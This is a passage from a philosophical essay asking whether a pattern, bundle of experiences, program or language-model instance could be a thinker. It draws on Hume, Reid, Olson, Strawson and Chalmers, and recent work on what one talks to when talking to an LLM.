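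Still, the critic's evidence for the rule is what competent speakers are willing to say, and here many of them are willing to say things that the rule appears to forbid. This fits poorly with the version on which only living beings can be the subject of a mental predicate, but rather well with Wittgenstein's reason for the rule. A company sues, advertises, hires and withdraws offers, and people go by such actions when they say that somebody intends or wants something. But a company doesn't wince, so speakers who followed the criteria one predicate at a time would attribute intentions to companies but not pain, which is roughly what Knobe and Prinz found. On that view, no single line separates things that have minds from things that don't, and Wittgenstein's "behaves like" test has to be applied separately for each verb.

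### From brains to abstract patterns

These replies to Bennett and Hacker give little support to the idea that a pattern, considered as a type, can think or feel. Searle holds that a thing can have a pain without being able to show it, which removes one obstacle to feeling in things that never behave. But he replaces the behavioural requirement with a causal one. In his account neurons produce consciousness, and a type has no neurons and produces nothing. Dennett attributes half-beliefs to parts that do some of what believing involves, such as registering the door and helping to steer the man through it, and a type does none of this.

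Figdor's view may look more promising to a pattern theorist, since it ties a mental predicate to a form that a person, a fly and a group of neurons might all share. The equation describes that form. But it relates one moment to the next, so whatever satisfies it has to change, while the equation itself doesn't change or choose between smells. A pattern theorist could fall back on the instance, the particular rise of *x* to its limit in one fly on one occasion. That event has a date, a duration and effects, since the fly walks off at the end of it. On the literalist's account, though, the fly decides, and the rise of *x* is its deciding.

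## A bundle of thoughts and experiences

Bundle theories of the self make no division between the one who decides and the deciding. According to these theories, a person is nothing more than a collection of mental events that are related in certain ways. Examples of such events are a twinge in the knee, a glimpse of a red door and a memory of breakfast.

In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", using "perception" for mental events of every kind. Whenever he looked inward for the self that other philosophers claimed to feel at every moment, he found some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, and never anything that had the perception. He also held that every genuine idea comes from an impression, meaning a sensation or feeling. The idea of a permanent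 self would have to come from an impression that stays the same throughout life, and nobody has such an impression.

Hume thought that resemblance and causation make the perceptions seem like one lasting thing. Memories resemble the experiences they are memories of, and one thought drives out another and brings in a third. He compared the mind to a republic, which can remain the same republic while its members and even its laws change, because its members affect and succeed one another. He also compared it to a theatre, but warned his readers not to imagine a building in which the scenes take place. A year later, in an appendix, he admitted that he could not explain what unites the perceptions in one mind.

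The "collection" of thoughts that a bundle theorist identifies with a person must be a large event with smaller events as its parts, as a war has battles. It can't be a set in the mathematical sense, because a set is an abstract object that never gains or loses a member. The large event is a particular, so there would be two bundles if two women had exactly similar streams of experience. It also has a beginning, an end and effects. Hume believed that most perceptions are nowhere in space, but Madden (2024) points out in *Personal Identity and the Self* that a modern theorist can place them inside brains. So the weak claim, that nothing abstract can think, doesn't rule out a thinking bundle.

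Other philosophers have come close to the bundle view by asking what it takes for someone to go on existing. Suppose surgeons move a woman's cerebrum, the part of the brain that her mental life depends on, into another woman's empty skull. The patient who wakes up has the first woman's memories and tastes, and most people who hear the story say that she is the first woman. They don't say this of the body left behind, which is still breathing but has no cerebrum. If they are right, a person lasts as long as a certain chain of mental states lasts, which suggests that she *is* the chain. Olson (2007), in *Bundles*, rejects the bundle view but agrees that it follows naturally from widely held claims about personal identity. The bundle view doesn't strictly follow, because the person might instead be a material thing that coincides with the body, as a statue coincides with a lump of clay, and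 lasts as long as the chain does.

### Reid's objection

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, replied, "I am not thought, I am not action, I am not feeling". He took himself to be something that thinks, acts and feels. In *Thomas Reid on personal identity*, Speaks (2006) asks whether this is an argument or just a statement of Reid's intuitions.

Reid's reason was that his thoughts and feelings changed every moment, whereas he had lasted for years. He also held that nothing can exist at two times unless it exists without a break in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he thought this forced Hume to accept either that the self is a substance that continues to exist or that nobody remains the same person.

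Hume more or less accepted the second option. He called the identity of a mind "fictitious", like that of an oak that has grown from a small plant and kept none of its original matter. A bundle theorist who wants people to last in a stricter sense can say that a whole may outlast its parts, as the Hundred Years War outlasted each of its battles. Reid's reason shows that he was not any one of his thoughts, but Hume never claimed that he was. Gaps in experience are a harder problem for the bundle theory. Hume conceded that during sound sleep, when he had no perceptions, he could truly be said not to exist, but few people would say that of a sleeping child. A later theorist can fill the gap by adding beliefs and other standing states to the bundle, but no one finds these by looking inward.

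Reid's own account of the self is hard to accept too. He believed that a person is an immaterial thing without parts, and argued that an amputated leg can't have been part of the person, or it would be entitled to a share of his estate. But a part of an owner need not own anything. Reid's reply to Hume doesn't depend on this account, because a human animal, which has parts, is also something that thinks.

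### Whether dances dance

Olson develops Reid's reply by comparing thinking with other activities. To say that thoughts or collections of thoughts think is like saying that movements move. It would imply that "Dances dance and games play", which he regards as the most elementary sort of metaphysical confusion. A collection of many thoughts doesn't think, just as a ball, which is an evening of many dances, doesn't dance.

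The comparison is persuasive, but some events do seem to do the very thing they consist of. A fire is plausibly a process, the burning of some logs, and people say without confusion that the fire burns. Olson could reply that "burn" has two uses. The logs burn because the flames consume them, while the fire burns only in the sense that it is going on. In that sense, "the thinking thinks" would mean only that some thinking is going on, which isn't enough to make the bundle a thinker. Still, the bundle theorist can ask why thinking should be like dancing, which requires a dancer, and not like, say, a flash of lightning, which nothing performs.

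Another of Olson's arguments doesn't depend on such comparisons. If a man with toothache is a bundle, his pain is one of the events in it. But the pain is also a state of his body, in that a certain organism, or its brain, is in a state of pain. If this means that the organism is in pain, then two things are in pain, the organism and the bundle, which hardly anyone believes. If it doesn't, the bundle theorist has to explain how something can be in a state of pain without being in pain. Olson (2003) presents a similar choice in *An Argument for Animalism*. Anyone who denies that we are animals must deny that there are human animals, that these animals can think, or that we are the thinking things located where we are.

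A bundle theorist could accept both sufferers. Madden describes a defence on which two subjects might share a single pain, just as two objects that share their matter can each weigh 150 pounds while the scales read only 150. But then the man in the chair can't tell which of the two he is, since the organism has all the same evidence.

The bundle theorist could instead deny that the pain is a state of the organism. Madden compares experiences with flashes of lightning over Berlin. The flashes make it true that Berlin is stormy, but they only occur there and aren't something Berlin does. If pains occur in organisms in this way, the organism is in pain only as Berlin is stormy, which is a case of derived predication. But the bundle also merely contains the pain, so it too would be in pain only in this derived sense. If containing a pain is enough for being in pain, then the bundle, the brain,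 the organism and perhaps the room they are in are all in pain. To exclude the others, the theorist would have to say that a thinker contains only mental events, and it is hard to see why having other parts should prevent a thing from thinking.

### Strawson on persons

P. F. Strawson, in chapter 3 of *Individuals* (1959), argued that nobody could single out experiences without singling out the people who have them. He started from two questions, set out in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare: why we ascribe thoughts and experiences to anything at all, and why we ascribe them to the same thing to which we ascribe bodily characteristics. A woman may say that she is cold, wants to go home and weighs nine stone, and she seems to be talking about one thing throughout. Descartes would have to regard this as loose talk, which the handout compares to a motorist with a leaking radiator saying "I'm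 overheating".

Strawson thought it was strictly correct. According to *Strawson's Concept of Person*, he gave persons the same basic standing as material bodies and held that a person is a single thing to which both sorts of predicate apply. Many ordinary predicates are hard to divide between a mind and a body. Coiling a rope, for instance, takes both moving hands and an intention.

His argument against unowned experiences concerns how we tell experiences apart. Many people have toothaches at any moment, and some of those toothaches are presumably exactly alike. In his view, a toothache is this particular one because it is this person's. He accused the philosopher Moritz Schlick of relying on the ownership that Schlick meant to explain away. Schlick suggested that people believe in an owner of experiences because the experiences all depend causally on one body. But that is true only if "the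 experiences" means all of *mine*, and if "mine" meant "dependent on this body", the claim would be trivial.

Madden finds weaknesses in this argument. Someone who denies that experiences have owners can say "these experiences" instead of "my experiences", and can explain the belief in an owner differently, for example as an effect of language. They can also take "mine" to mean "belonging to this bundle". I would add that the way we single something out needn't reveal what it depends on. Historians may identify a hat as the one Napoleon wore at Waterloo, but the same hat could have belonged to somebody else.

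Strawson does have a good case against anyone who believes only in bodies and unbundled experiences. If pain comes from damage to one body and sights come through the eyes of another, there might be two subjects, or one subject with two bodies. Facts about which body causes which experience don't settle the question. But a bundle theorist can settle it by asking whether the pain and the sights are causally connected in the way that makes a single bundle.

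Bodily predicates are a more lasting problem. A bundle of experiences does not weigh nine stone or coil ropes, so if I am one, most of what people say about me is like the motorist's remark about his radiator. Snowdon argues in *‘Persons’ and Persons* that the questions Strawson began from are dubious. This seems reasonable, since nobody asks why we ascribe both a colour and a weight to the same apple. If human beings simply have both mental and bodily properties, there may be nothing special to explain, but this favours the view that we are animals over the view that we are bundles.

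### James's passing thought

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), raised a different difficulty for bundles. If twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can, nobody is thinking the sentence, however close together they stand. Likewise, a hundred feelings side by side don't add up to an awareness of all hundred. James concluded that at any moment there is one undivided thought, which takes in everything the person is then aware of. He held that this passing thought is itself the thinker, and that psychologists need not look for another.

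On this account no thinker lasts long, so James had to explain why each of us seems to be a single self. The present thought includes a memory of certain earlier thoughts, which feel warm and intimate in a way that other people's thoughts don't. James said that the present thought appropriates these earlier ones, as a rancher picks out the cattle that carry his brand. When it ends, the next thought appropriates it and everything it had appropriated, so ownership passes from thought to thought and no owner is permanent.

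James's view improves on Hume's in one respect, since it doesn't require many separate thoughts to think together. Reid's objection to it is also weaker for some mental predicates than for others. A thought can be about supper, so perhaps it isn't absurd to call the thought aware of supper. But hunger is not hungry, and a wish to go home does not want to go home. James could answer that he meant the whole conscious state, not the hunger or the wish within it, but it sounds no better to say that the whole state wants to go home.

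The more serious problem concerns time. If the thinker is the passing thought, nobody does a long division from beginning to end, because the thinker that writes down the remainder didn't exist when the sum began. Likewise, when a woman remembers her grandmother, the thinker that remembers never met her. The argument from Leibniz's law also applies. If I learned to swim thirty years ago and no passing thought is more than a few seconds old, I am not a passing thought. James can say that I am the whole stream, but then the stream thinks only because its present member does, so "thinks" applies to the person only derivatively, and she is no longer the primary subject of her own thoughts.

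### Thinking without a thinker

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, complained that Descartes claimed too much by saying "I think" and should have said "it is thinking", as we say "it is lightning". A pattern theorist who accepts this rejects the first premise of the argument against pattern theories, that I think and feel. If nothing thinks, then I don't think either, so the fact that bundles don't think doesn't show that I am not a bundle.

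Madden examines a modern version, which he calls the no-bearer theory. It holds that an experience does not by its nature depend on something that has it, in the way that a grin depends on somebody who grins. The case for it combines Hume's report of what he found within himself with the principle that experiences have no hidden nature. The argument is that if experiences had bearers, we could tell by reflecting on them, and we can't.

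Critics object that an experience could then exist on its own, which seems as absurd as the grin that the Cheshire Cat leaves behind in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Madden describes two answers. The first compares experience to lightning, which can't occur without charged particles and a difference in electrical potential but doesn't need to belong to any particular object. An experience may similarly require suitable physical conditions without requiring an owner. The second, bolder answer is that a momentary experience in empty space is possible. We may think otherwise only because, when we try to imagine one, we imagine being aware of it.

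G. E. Moore made the better objection that people who look inward and find no subject are looking at the wrong thing. Someone who closes his eyes and lists an orange glow, a distant engine and a taste of coffee has listed what he is aware of, but not his awareness of it. On Moore's view, seeing is a relation between a subject and what the subject sees, so it needs a subject just as a collision needs two things that collide. Others think that seeing blue is a modification of someone's consciousness rather than a relation. Madden suggests that this second account is easier for the no-bearer theorist to accommodate, because he can reinterpret the modification as a free-standing instance of a quality. So whether experiences need bearers depends partly on which account of perception is right, and that is unsettled.

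Derek Parfit made a milder proposal in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He claimed that we could describe a life completely in impersonal terms, by listing what was thought, felt and done and how these events were connected, without claiming that somebody had the thoughts. The description would mention persons only as what some of the thoughts were about. Parfit didn't deny that thinkers exist, only that a thinker is anything separate from a brain, a body and a series of events. His proposal therefore does little to undermine the premise that something thinks, since being able to describe thoughts without mentioning a thinker doesn't show that there isn't one.

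Impersonal descriptions must also include which thoughts go together. Suppose one thought is that it is raining, and another is that if it is raining the match is off. Together they can lead someone to stay at home only if both occur in the same mind. Parfit can say that they belong to the same life, but he must explain "same life" by relations between events, which is close to the problem that Hume could not solve in his appendix.

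Olson thinks the no-subject reply implies that we don't exist. He writes that his chapter has an author, and that if nobody is thinking its thoughts, he doesn't exist. Worse, if there could be thinking without a thinker, everything might appear just as it does with nobody for it to appear to, and we would lose our grounds for believing that we exist. Madden argues that even if experiences have no bearer, it doesn't immediately follow that we are nothing. "I" might refer to a bundle of experiences, or to a bundle together with its body, and such a thing could own its experiences in a looser sense.

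But Madden's own proposal about "I" does not help the bundle theorist. He holds that the word refers to whatever we would count as knowing most about through eyesight, memory, the feeling of our own posture and what others tell us about ourselves. He thinks the most plausible candidate is a human animal, even though we make some mistakes about it. If he is right, each of us is an animal and not a bundle, even if experiences have no bearers.

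### If the dancer is the dance

A bundle theorist could insist that dances do dance. On a process ontology, as Olson describes it, every concrete thing is a process or event. A stone is a slow process and a wildfire a rapid one. The dancer is either the dance or a longer process that includes it, so the dance has the dancer's weight and preferences while it lasts. W. V. Quine argued similarly in 1960 that if physical objects extend through time as well as space, they can't be distinguished from events. On this view, a man's adolescence is a part of him, as his nose is, but it includes all of him for a few years.

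This reply answers Reid's objection directly, but it implies that many things think whenever one person does. Olson points out that, on the theory of temporal parts, a thing has a property at a time if its part at that time has it. If the stretch of a woman's life that began this morning is now thinking, then so is the woman, and so is the stretch that began last Tuesday. All of them can say "I", and some of the stretches may end before she does.

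The reply may also identify the thinker with the wrong process. While the dancer dances, she is also digesting her lunch. If she is the dance, and for the same reason she is the digestion, then the dance is the digestion, which is false. A process ontologist can avoid this by identifying her only with the sum of all the processes in her. But that sum includes her digestion, her breathing and the growth of her hair, so the thing that thinks is the whole life of an organism, and her thoughts and experiences are a small part of it. The theorist could add that this part thinks too, but then there are again two sufferers whenever she has toothache.

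## A computer program

People who say that a person is a pattern often have a computer program in mind. A program is a list of instructions for a computer to follow, and the same program can run on different computers. If a person were a program, she could in principle run on several machines, or move from an old machine to a new one.

In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson separates the question of whether thought could occur in a computer from the question of what would be doing the thinking. Thinking may be like keeping time, which clockwork, sand and water can all do, or it may need living tissue. He points out that writers usually ask whether intelligence could be "embodied" or "implemented" in an electronic system, which leaves out the thinker. Learning that it could would not tell us whether the intelligent thing was the computer, one of its chips or the program.

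### Think 1.3

Olson imagines a software company that develops Think 1.3, an artificial intelligence program, and offers it for download. Suppose Rosa in Leeds and Tom in Lima both install it, and real thought then occurs in both machines. Could the program be the thinker?

The program that the company wrote and gave a version number is a type, and Rosa and Tom have the same one. Each of them also has a copy, which is an arrangement of electric charges in a particular memory chip. When Rosa starts the program, she begins a run, an event that lasts until she shuts the program down. Olson uses the name "program view" for the theory that the type thinks. He finds it "impossible to take seriously" for three reasons.

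A problem with treating the type as a thinker is that it exists before any computer runs it. Think 1.3 existed as soon as the programmers had worked out the instructions, and it would have existed even if nobody had ever built a computer. So if the type is a thinker, a world without computers could contain highly sophisticated artificial thinkers. A defender can answer that the type thinks only when it runs. This answer has some merit, since a person in a dreamless sleep also exists without thinking. But it makes the type's thinking depend on its runs, and many of those can happen at once.

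Suppose the thinker in Leeds is happy and the thinker in Lima is not. On the program view they are one thinker, Think 1.3, so Think 1.3 is both happy and not happy, which is a contradiction. No contradiction arises if the thinkers are the two computers or the two runs, because then one thing is happy and a different thing isn't.

Olson's remaining reason is that types don't change. If Tom spills coffee on a sheet of white paper, the paper changes but the colour white does not. Olson allows that a type's relations to other things can change. When a referee sends a footballer off, the number 22 stops being the number of players on the field, though the number itself stays the same. But thinkers have to change in themselves, because they gain and lose beliefs and see first one thing and then another. Even a program that rewrites its own instructions as it runs changes only the copy in one machine's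 memory, and the list of instructions that the company published stays as it was.

### Happy in one run, unhappy in another

A defender of the program view can answer the charge of contradiction by saying that Think 1.3 might be happy in Rosa's run and unhappy in Tom's. In the same way, a road can be wide in Kent and narrow in Sussex, and a woman can be happy on Monday and unhappy on Tuesday. "Think 1.3 is happy" would then be incomplete, like "Leeds is to the north", until the speaker said which run they meant.

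This removes the contradiction, but only if happiness can be a relation between a program and a run. The road example doesn't support that, because the road is wide in Kent by having a stretch there that is simply wide. If Think 1.3 is happy in Leeds because the run there is simply happy, or because Rosa's computer is, then the run or the computer is the primary subject of the happiness, and the program is happy only derivatively. The defender must instead hold that nothing in Leeds is simply happy, and that all happiness is a relation between a type and a run.

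The comparison with days is better, because a person who lasts does have different moods at different times, and some philosophers analyse this as a relation to times. David Lewis objected in 1986 that such an analysis turns a thing's shape into a relation, when shape seems to be something the thing has in itself. The same objection can be made about moods. But even if we accept relations to times, the woman's states on Monday and Tuesday are connected in a way that the program's states in the two runs are not. On Tuesday she can remember having been happy and wonder what went wrong. If she learns on Monday that the shop shuts at noon on Tuesdays, and notices on Tuesday that it is half past twelve, she concludes that the shop is shut and stays at home. If Think 1.3 learns the closing time only in Leeds and looks at the clock only in Lima, it doesn't draw that conclusion in either place. We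 expect a thinker to be able to combine its beliefs, at least sometimes, and the program can do this within a run but not across runs.

The defence also makes Olson's point about change harder to answer. If happiness is a relation between a program and a run of it, Think 1.3 becomes unhappy in Leeds in much the way that 22 stops being the number of players. Only Rosa's computer changes in itself. A defender could say that mental change is always like this, but that would mean that someone who becomes miserable does not change in herself, which few people who have been miserable will believe.

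### What functionalism leaves open

The program view probably owes much of its appeal to functionalism, the theory that a state is a mental state because of its causes and effects. On this theory, pain is roughly the state that injuries cause and that leads to wincing, worry and avoiding whatever did the damage. It doesn't matter what the state consists of, so silicon might do as well as nerve cells.

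This implies little about programs, as a ticket machine shows. Suppose a ticket costs two coins and the machine starts in state A. The first coin moves it to state B without releasing a ticket. The second releases a ticket and returns the machine to state A. Being in state B is waiting for one more coin. A machine made of cogs and a machine made of chips can both be in state B, because the state is defined only by its causes and effects. The description of the two states is a small program, but only the machine waits for a coin.

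Functionalists hold that belief and pain are like state B on a far larger scale. Their theory explains what makes a state a belief, but leaves open whether the thing in that state is a computer, a chip or something else. It does give a reason to exclude the type, because only something that coins or injuries can affect could be in a state caused by them.

The slogan that the mind is the brain's software does not imply that a person is software if "mind" means the way a brain is organised, or what it can do. In that sense, a person has a mind roughly as a laptop has an operating system. To conclude that she *is* software, one must also assume that she is identical with her mind. That assumption is easy to make without noticing, because "mind" can also mean the one who thinks, as in "great minds think alike".

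John Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, addresses a different question, whether running a program is enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rule book for matching the shapes of the characters. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program can't be enough, because a program deals with symbols only by their form and so can't supply their meaning. If he is right, Rosa's computer doesn't understand anything merely because it runs Think 1.3, and there may be no thinker to look for. Olson's three objections to the type still stand if Searle is wrong.

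One reply to Searle does concern the subject of thought. According to this reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, book and notes does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. A critic may insist that a second thinker, who does understand Chinese, would then share Searle's body. That would be surprising, but the critic isn't proposing that the rule book understands Chinese.

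### The computer itself

If thought can occur in computers, Olson thinks the best answer is that the thinker is the computer or some part of it, because the machine carries out the instructions, which do nothing by themselves. This also fits his view that people are animals. If we are, we should expect an artificial thinker to be the corresponding physical object. The weak claim allows this answer, but the strong claim would rule out thought in a computer that just sits on a desk.

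Olson admits that the hardware view is hard to accept. Suppose Rosa runs Think 1.3 on her computer for an hour. On the hardware view, an unintelligent object becomes intelligent for an hour and then stops being so. It is tempting to say instead that a new being came into existence when the program started and perished when Rosa shut it down and erased the data. Or suppose she copies all the data to a new computer and wipes the old one. On the hardware view, the thinker consists of metal and plastic, so transferring the data doesn't move it to the new machine. The new machine seems to remember talking to her last week, but its memory is false because it was in a warehouse then, and the machine that did talk to her no longer thinks.

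How much this matters depends on a dispute about human beings. Anyone who thinks the woman in the transplant story goes with her cerebrum, memories and tastes will want to say something similar about artificial thinkers. Olson thinks the operation merely gives the recipient a new organ. He can therefore accept the unwelcome consequences of the hardware view, but he says it would be important news if the possibility of artificial intelligence refuted the dominant theory of personal identity.

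Some philosophers try to avoid the choice by saying that the thinker coincides with the computer, as a statue does with its clay, and that erasing the data destroys only the thinker. Olson objects that the computer would then be unconscious despite having the same physical structure, history and surroundings as a conscious being. If the computer were conscious too, there would be two thinkers in the same place.

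Another difficulty is where the thinker's boundaries lie. Nobody supposes that the mouse and the power cable would be parts of it, so some principle should exclude them. For organisms, Olson suggests that something is part of an animal if the animal's life takes it up. The bloodstream nourishes a hand, for example, but not a glove. For a computer, the best principle he can think of is that the thinker's parts are the things directly involved in its thinking, which would make it a thin, spidery object weighing an ounce or two. If this holds for thinkers in general, people don't have hands, since hands aren't directly involved in thinking. Worse, nobody could both see a face and remember a name, because these use different parts of the brain, and so the thing that sees would have different parts from the thing that remembers.

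One could say that every candidate thinks, including the chip, the whole computer, and even the computer together with the desk. Olson replies that hardly any other property works this way. A chip and a desk, for example, don't weigh the same. The most obvious explanation for why thinking would be different is that there are no hard facts about what thinks, and people ascribe thoughts wherever it is useful, as when they say that a photocopier thinks it's out of paper. But then computers would never have been an interesting case. Vague boundaries are easy to accept for cars, since little depends on whether a roof rack is part of the car, but they are harder to accept for pain, because whether something is suffering doesn't seem to depend on how people describe it.

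### One model and many conversations

Think 1.3 is imaginary, but real programs now hold vast numbers of conversations at once. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a fixed calculation with billions of numerical settings, or weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Companies install the same weights on machines in many places, so when somebody types "Are you happy?", it isn't obvious what they are talking to.

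In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers several candidates and is cautious about attributing minds to them. According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says a system has a *quasi-belief* whenever its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. He considers quasi-beliefs easy to have, and grants them to a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat.

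The first candidate is the model, the mathematical function that the network's weights and design define. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons that Chalmers gives against it. A model need not have any instances, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single character fits it. These reasons closely resemble Olson's objections to Think 1.3, though the last is milder, since Olson derives a contradiction and Chalmers only a lack of coherence.

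Some people locate the subject at this level. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, defines a "Base Model View", on which any being whose welfare matters exists at the level of the base model. The post links this view to an idea Jonathan Birch has discussed, that there is one conscious subject behind all the characters a model plays. If "base model" means the function, Olson's objections apply in full. If it means all the machines running the weights, taken together, the subject is concrete but spread over several continents, and no information passes between most of its conversations.

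The next candidate is a hardware instance, a particular machine running the model. Chalmers rejects it because a company may send one message in a conversation to a server in New York, the next to Texas and a third to California, while each server also handles other people's conversations. He therefore considers a *virtual instance*, which Beckmann and Butlin define as the model running on a single conversation, on whatever hardware. But companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast one to a slower one that reasons at length. To cover this, Chalmers introduces the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes him as favouring virtual instances when a conversation uses one model and threads when it uses several.

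According to the online essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, Chalmers compares such things to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. The cart is real even though many machines maintain it. The comparison supports the belief that a thread exists more than the belief that it thinks, because a virtual cart with a kettle in it doesn't contain an actual kettle. The cart still serves the shopper's purposes equally well, and one would expect the same of quasi-beliefs.

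### Ten doctors and a rhyme

Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting companion in a chatbot is an illusion, because every step of the conversation is a separate event. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his observation that ten different data centres may handle ten exchanges. He compares this with a medical practice where patients see a new doctor each time, and where detailed notes don't turn the doctors into one doctor. Keeling and Street reply that the comparison fails when the same model runs on each server. If the second doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous.

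Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at what a model carries forward besides the written text. For every token, each of many components called attention heads computes two lists of numbers, a key *k* and a value *v*, and the machine stores them. At a later token the head computes a query *q* and compares it with each stored key. It then takes a weighted average of the values,

*s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*v*ₙ

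where the shares *s* add up to 1 and a share is large if its key matches the query well. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, and 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers.

Some of this resembles an intention. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activity representing "rabbit" had already appeared at the line break, and it influenced the words that followed. Beckmann and Butlin ask what would happen if the company switched models after "His hunger". The new model would receive the words but none of the stored numbers, which only the old model can use. It would process the text from the start, form its own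 plan, and perhaps write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." They conclude that such a conversation contains two successive minds, if it contains any, and so prefer the virtual instance to the thread as the candidate for a mind.

A move between servers that run the same model is less drastic. The second server usually rebuilds the keys and values from the text, and they come out almost exactly as before. Beckmann and Butlin allow us to describe this either as one virtual instance whose states lapse and return, or as a series of instances that each begin by repeating the history of the last. A rebuilt state is of the same type as the old one, but that doesn't settle whether it belongs to the same individual. Two servers could also rebuild the same conversation at once and continue it differently, and then neither would have a better claim to be the original.

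Congdon doubts that there are threads in any deep sense. Many models send each token through a different selection of sub-networks, and two models could even write alternate tokens of a reply, which he expects would still be coherent. Beckmann and Butlin can account for the sub-networks, because the attention heads in such models stay the same throughout. But if two models alternated, each would need its own keys and values for the entire text, including the tokens the other wrote. By Beckmann and Butlin's standard, there would be two virtual instances from start to finish, and neither would be the author of the sentence "I'm glad I could help."

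### Which objections remain

Much of this debate is about when an interlocutor at one time is the same as an interlocutor at another. Rich connections between earlier and later states are relevant to that, but they don't settle Olson's question of what thing is in those states. The table shows how his objections apply to each candidate.

| Candidate | Abstract or concrete | Could exist if nobody built a computer | Happy and not happy at once, if conversations differ | Can change in itself |
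|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as a function | abstract | yes | yes | no |
| A hardware instance | concrete | no | yes, if it serves several conversations | yes |
| A virtual instance | concrete | no | no | yes |
| A thread | concrete, on a charitable reading | no | no | yes |

Chalmers, as Congdon quotes him, builds the thread from pairs, each consisting of an instance and a period of time. In mathematics a pair is a kind of set, and sets are abstract, so the thread taken literally would be abstract too. He presumably means the stretch of a machine's activity during that period, which is concrete.

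The entry for hardware shows that Olson's contradiction doesn't require an abstract subject. If a chip processed a cheerful conversation and a gloomy one at the same instant, and were the thinker in both, it would be happy and not happy. This problem didn't arise for Rosa's laptop because it ran Think 1.3 only once. In a data centre, a defender of the hardware view would have to identify a different part of the machine as the thinker in each conversation, but the conversations use the same circuits and stored weights. Each conversation has its own keys and values in memory, but memory that computes nothing is a poor candidate for a thinker.

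A virtual instance is more naturally described as the *processing* for one conversation, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it at one point. Two conversations then involve two processes, even on one chip. But processing is something that machines do, so the view that the processing thinks faces the same objection as the view that a bundle of electronic events thinks, namely that dances don't dance. A philosopher who believes in temporal parts can instead say that the instance is a material thing, made up of a server in New York for a few seconds and then a server in Texas. That object still shares its chips with other conversations, so the contradiction returns.

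Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, thinks the trouble starts with the phrase "the AI". Behind a chat window there may be a model, a database, a scheduler, a search tool and a cloud service, and he suggests that the unity users perceive may belong mainly to the interface. This is Olson's problem about the mouse and the power cable on a larger scale. Listing the parts doesn't show that nothing there could think, since one could also list a woman's organs. But her organs belong to one living animal, and nobody has found an equally good reason to count some of the equipment in a data centre as a single thing.

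Beckmann and Butlin suspect that no single answer will prove clearly correct, and they add two candidates based on personas, the stable characters that models adopt. For quasi-beliefs, several answers could be acceptable, because a quasi-believer is anything that people can usefully interpret as a believer. Accepting several answers for pain or happiness would be the relaxed attitude that Olson rejects. People will still describe models in general terms. Congdon, for example, mentions that the Claude models seem to support animal welfare in conversation after conversation. If such a remark describes what a mathematical function's instances tend to do, it can be true even if the function itself does not care about animals.

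## Novels, symphonies and species: abstract things described through their instances

A pattern theorist may want to claim that the pattern itself thinks, and not only that its instances tend to. People say that a symphony is loud, that a novel is witty and that the grizzly bear has a hump on its shoulders. These sentences seem to be true, and they seem to be about types. If a symphony is loud because its performances are loud, perhaps a pattern thinks because its instances think. This appeal to derived predication is the best defence of the view that a person is a type. On this account, a type does nothing without its instances, but some of what is true of them is also true of it. Whether the defence works depends on what makes it true that a symphony is loud.

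### Flags made of linen

In *Art and Its Objects* (1968), Richard Wollheim gave the rule that a type shares a property with its instances only if nothing could be an instance without it. A piece of cloth has to be coloured and rectangular to be a Union Jack, so the Union Jack itself, the type, is coloured and rectangular. But if every Union Jack happened to be linen, the type would still not be linen.

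The rule needs an exception for properties that instances have simply because they are particular things. No performance of the *Moonlight Sonata* could be a type, so without the exception the rule would imply that the sonata isn't a type either. Kleinschmidt and Ross raised this difficulty in 2012, and Liebesman and Magidor, in *Copredication and Property Inheritance*, conclude from it that a type need not inherit even a property that all its instances must have.

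Suppose a woman is a type and her one instance has a toothache this afternoon. If something could be an instance of her without having a toothache this afternoon, the toothache belongs only to the instance, as a linen binding belongs to one copy of a novel and not to the novel itself. For the woman to have the toothache, the theorist would have to make it part of the type, as a composer writes a discord into a symphony. But then she could not have avoided it by going to the dentist in March, because anyone who had done so would have been an instance of a different type. She would also have the toothache even if she never had an instance, just as a symphony contains its discord even if no orchestra has played it.

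Nicholas Wolterstorff proposed in 1975 that types and their instances share predicates but not properties. A particular bear growls by making a noise, while the Grizzly, meaning the kind, growls in the sense that nothing can be a properly formed grizzly unless it growls. Similarly, "the pattern thinks" would mean that a properly formed instance of it thinks. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the pattern theorist, because I don't mean anything like this when I say that I think.

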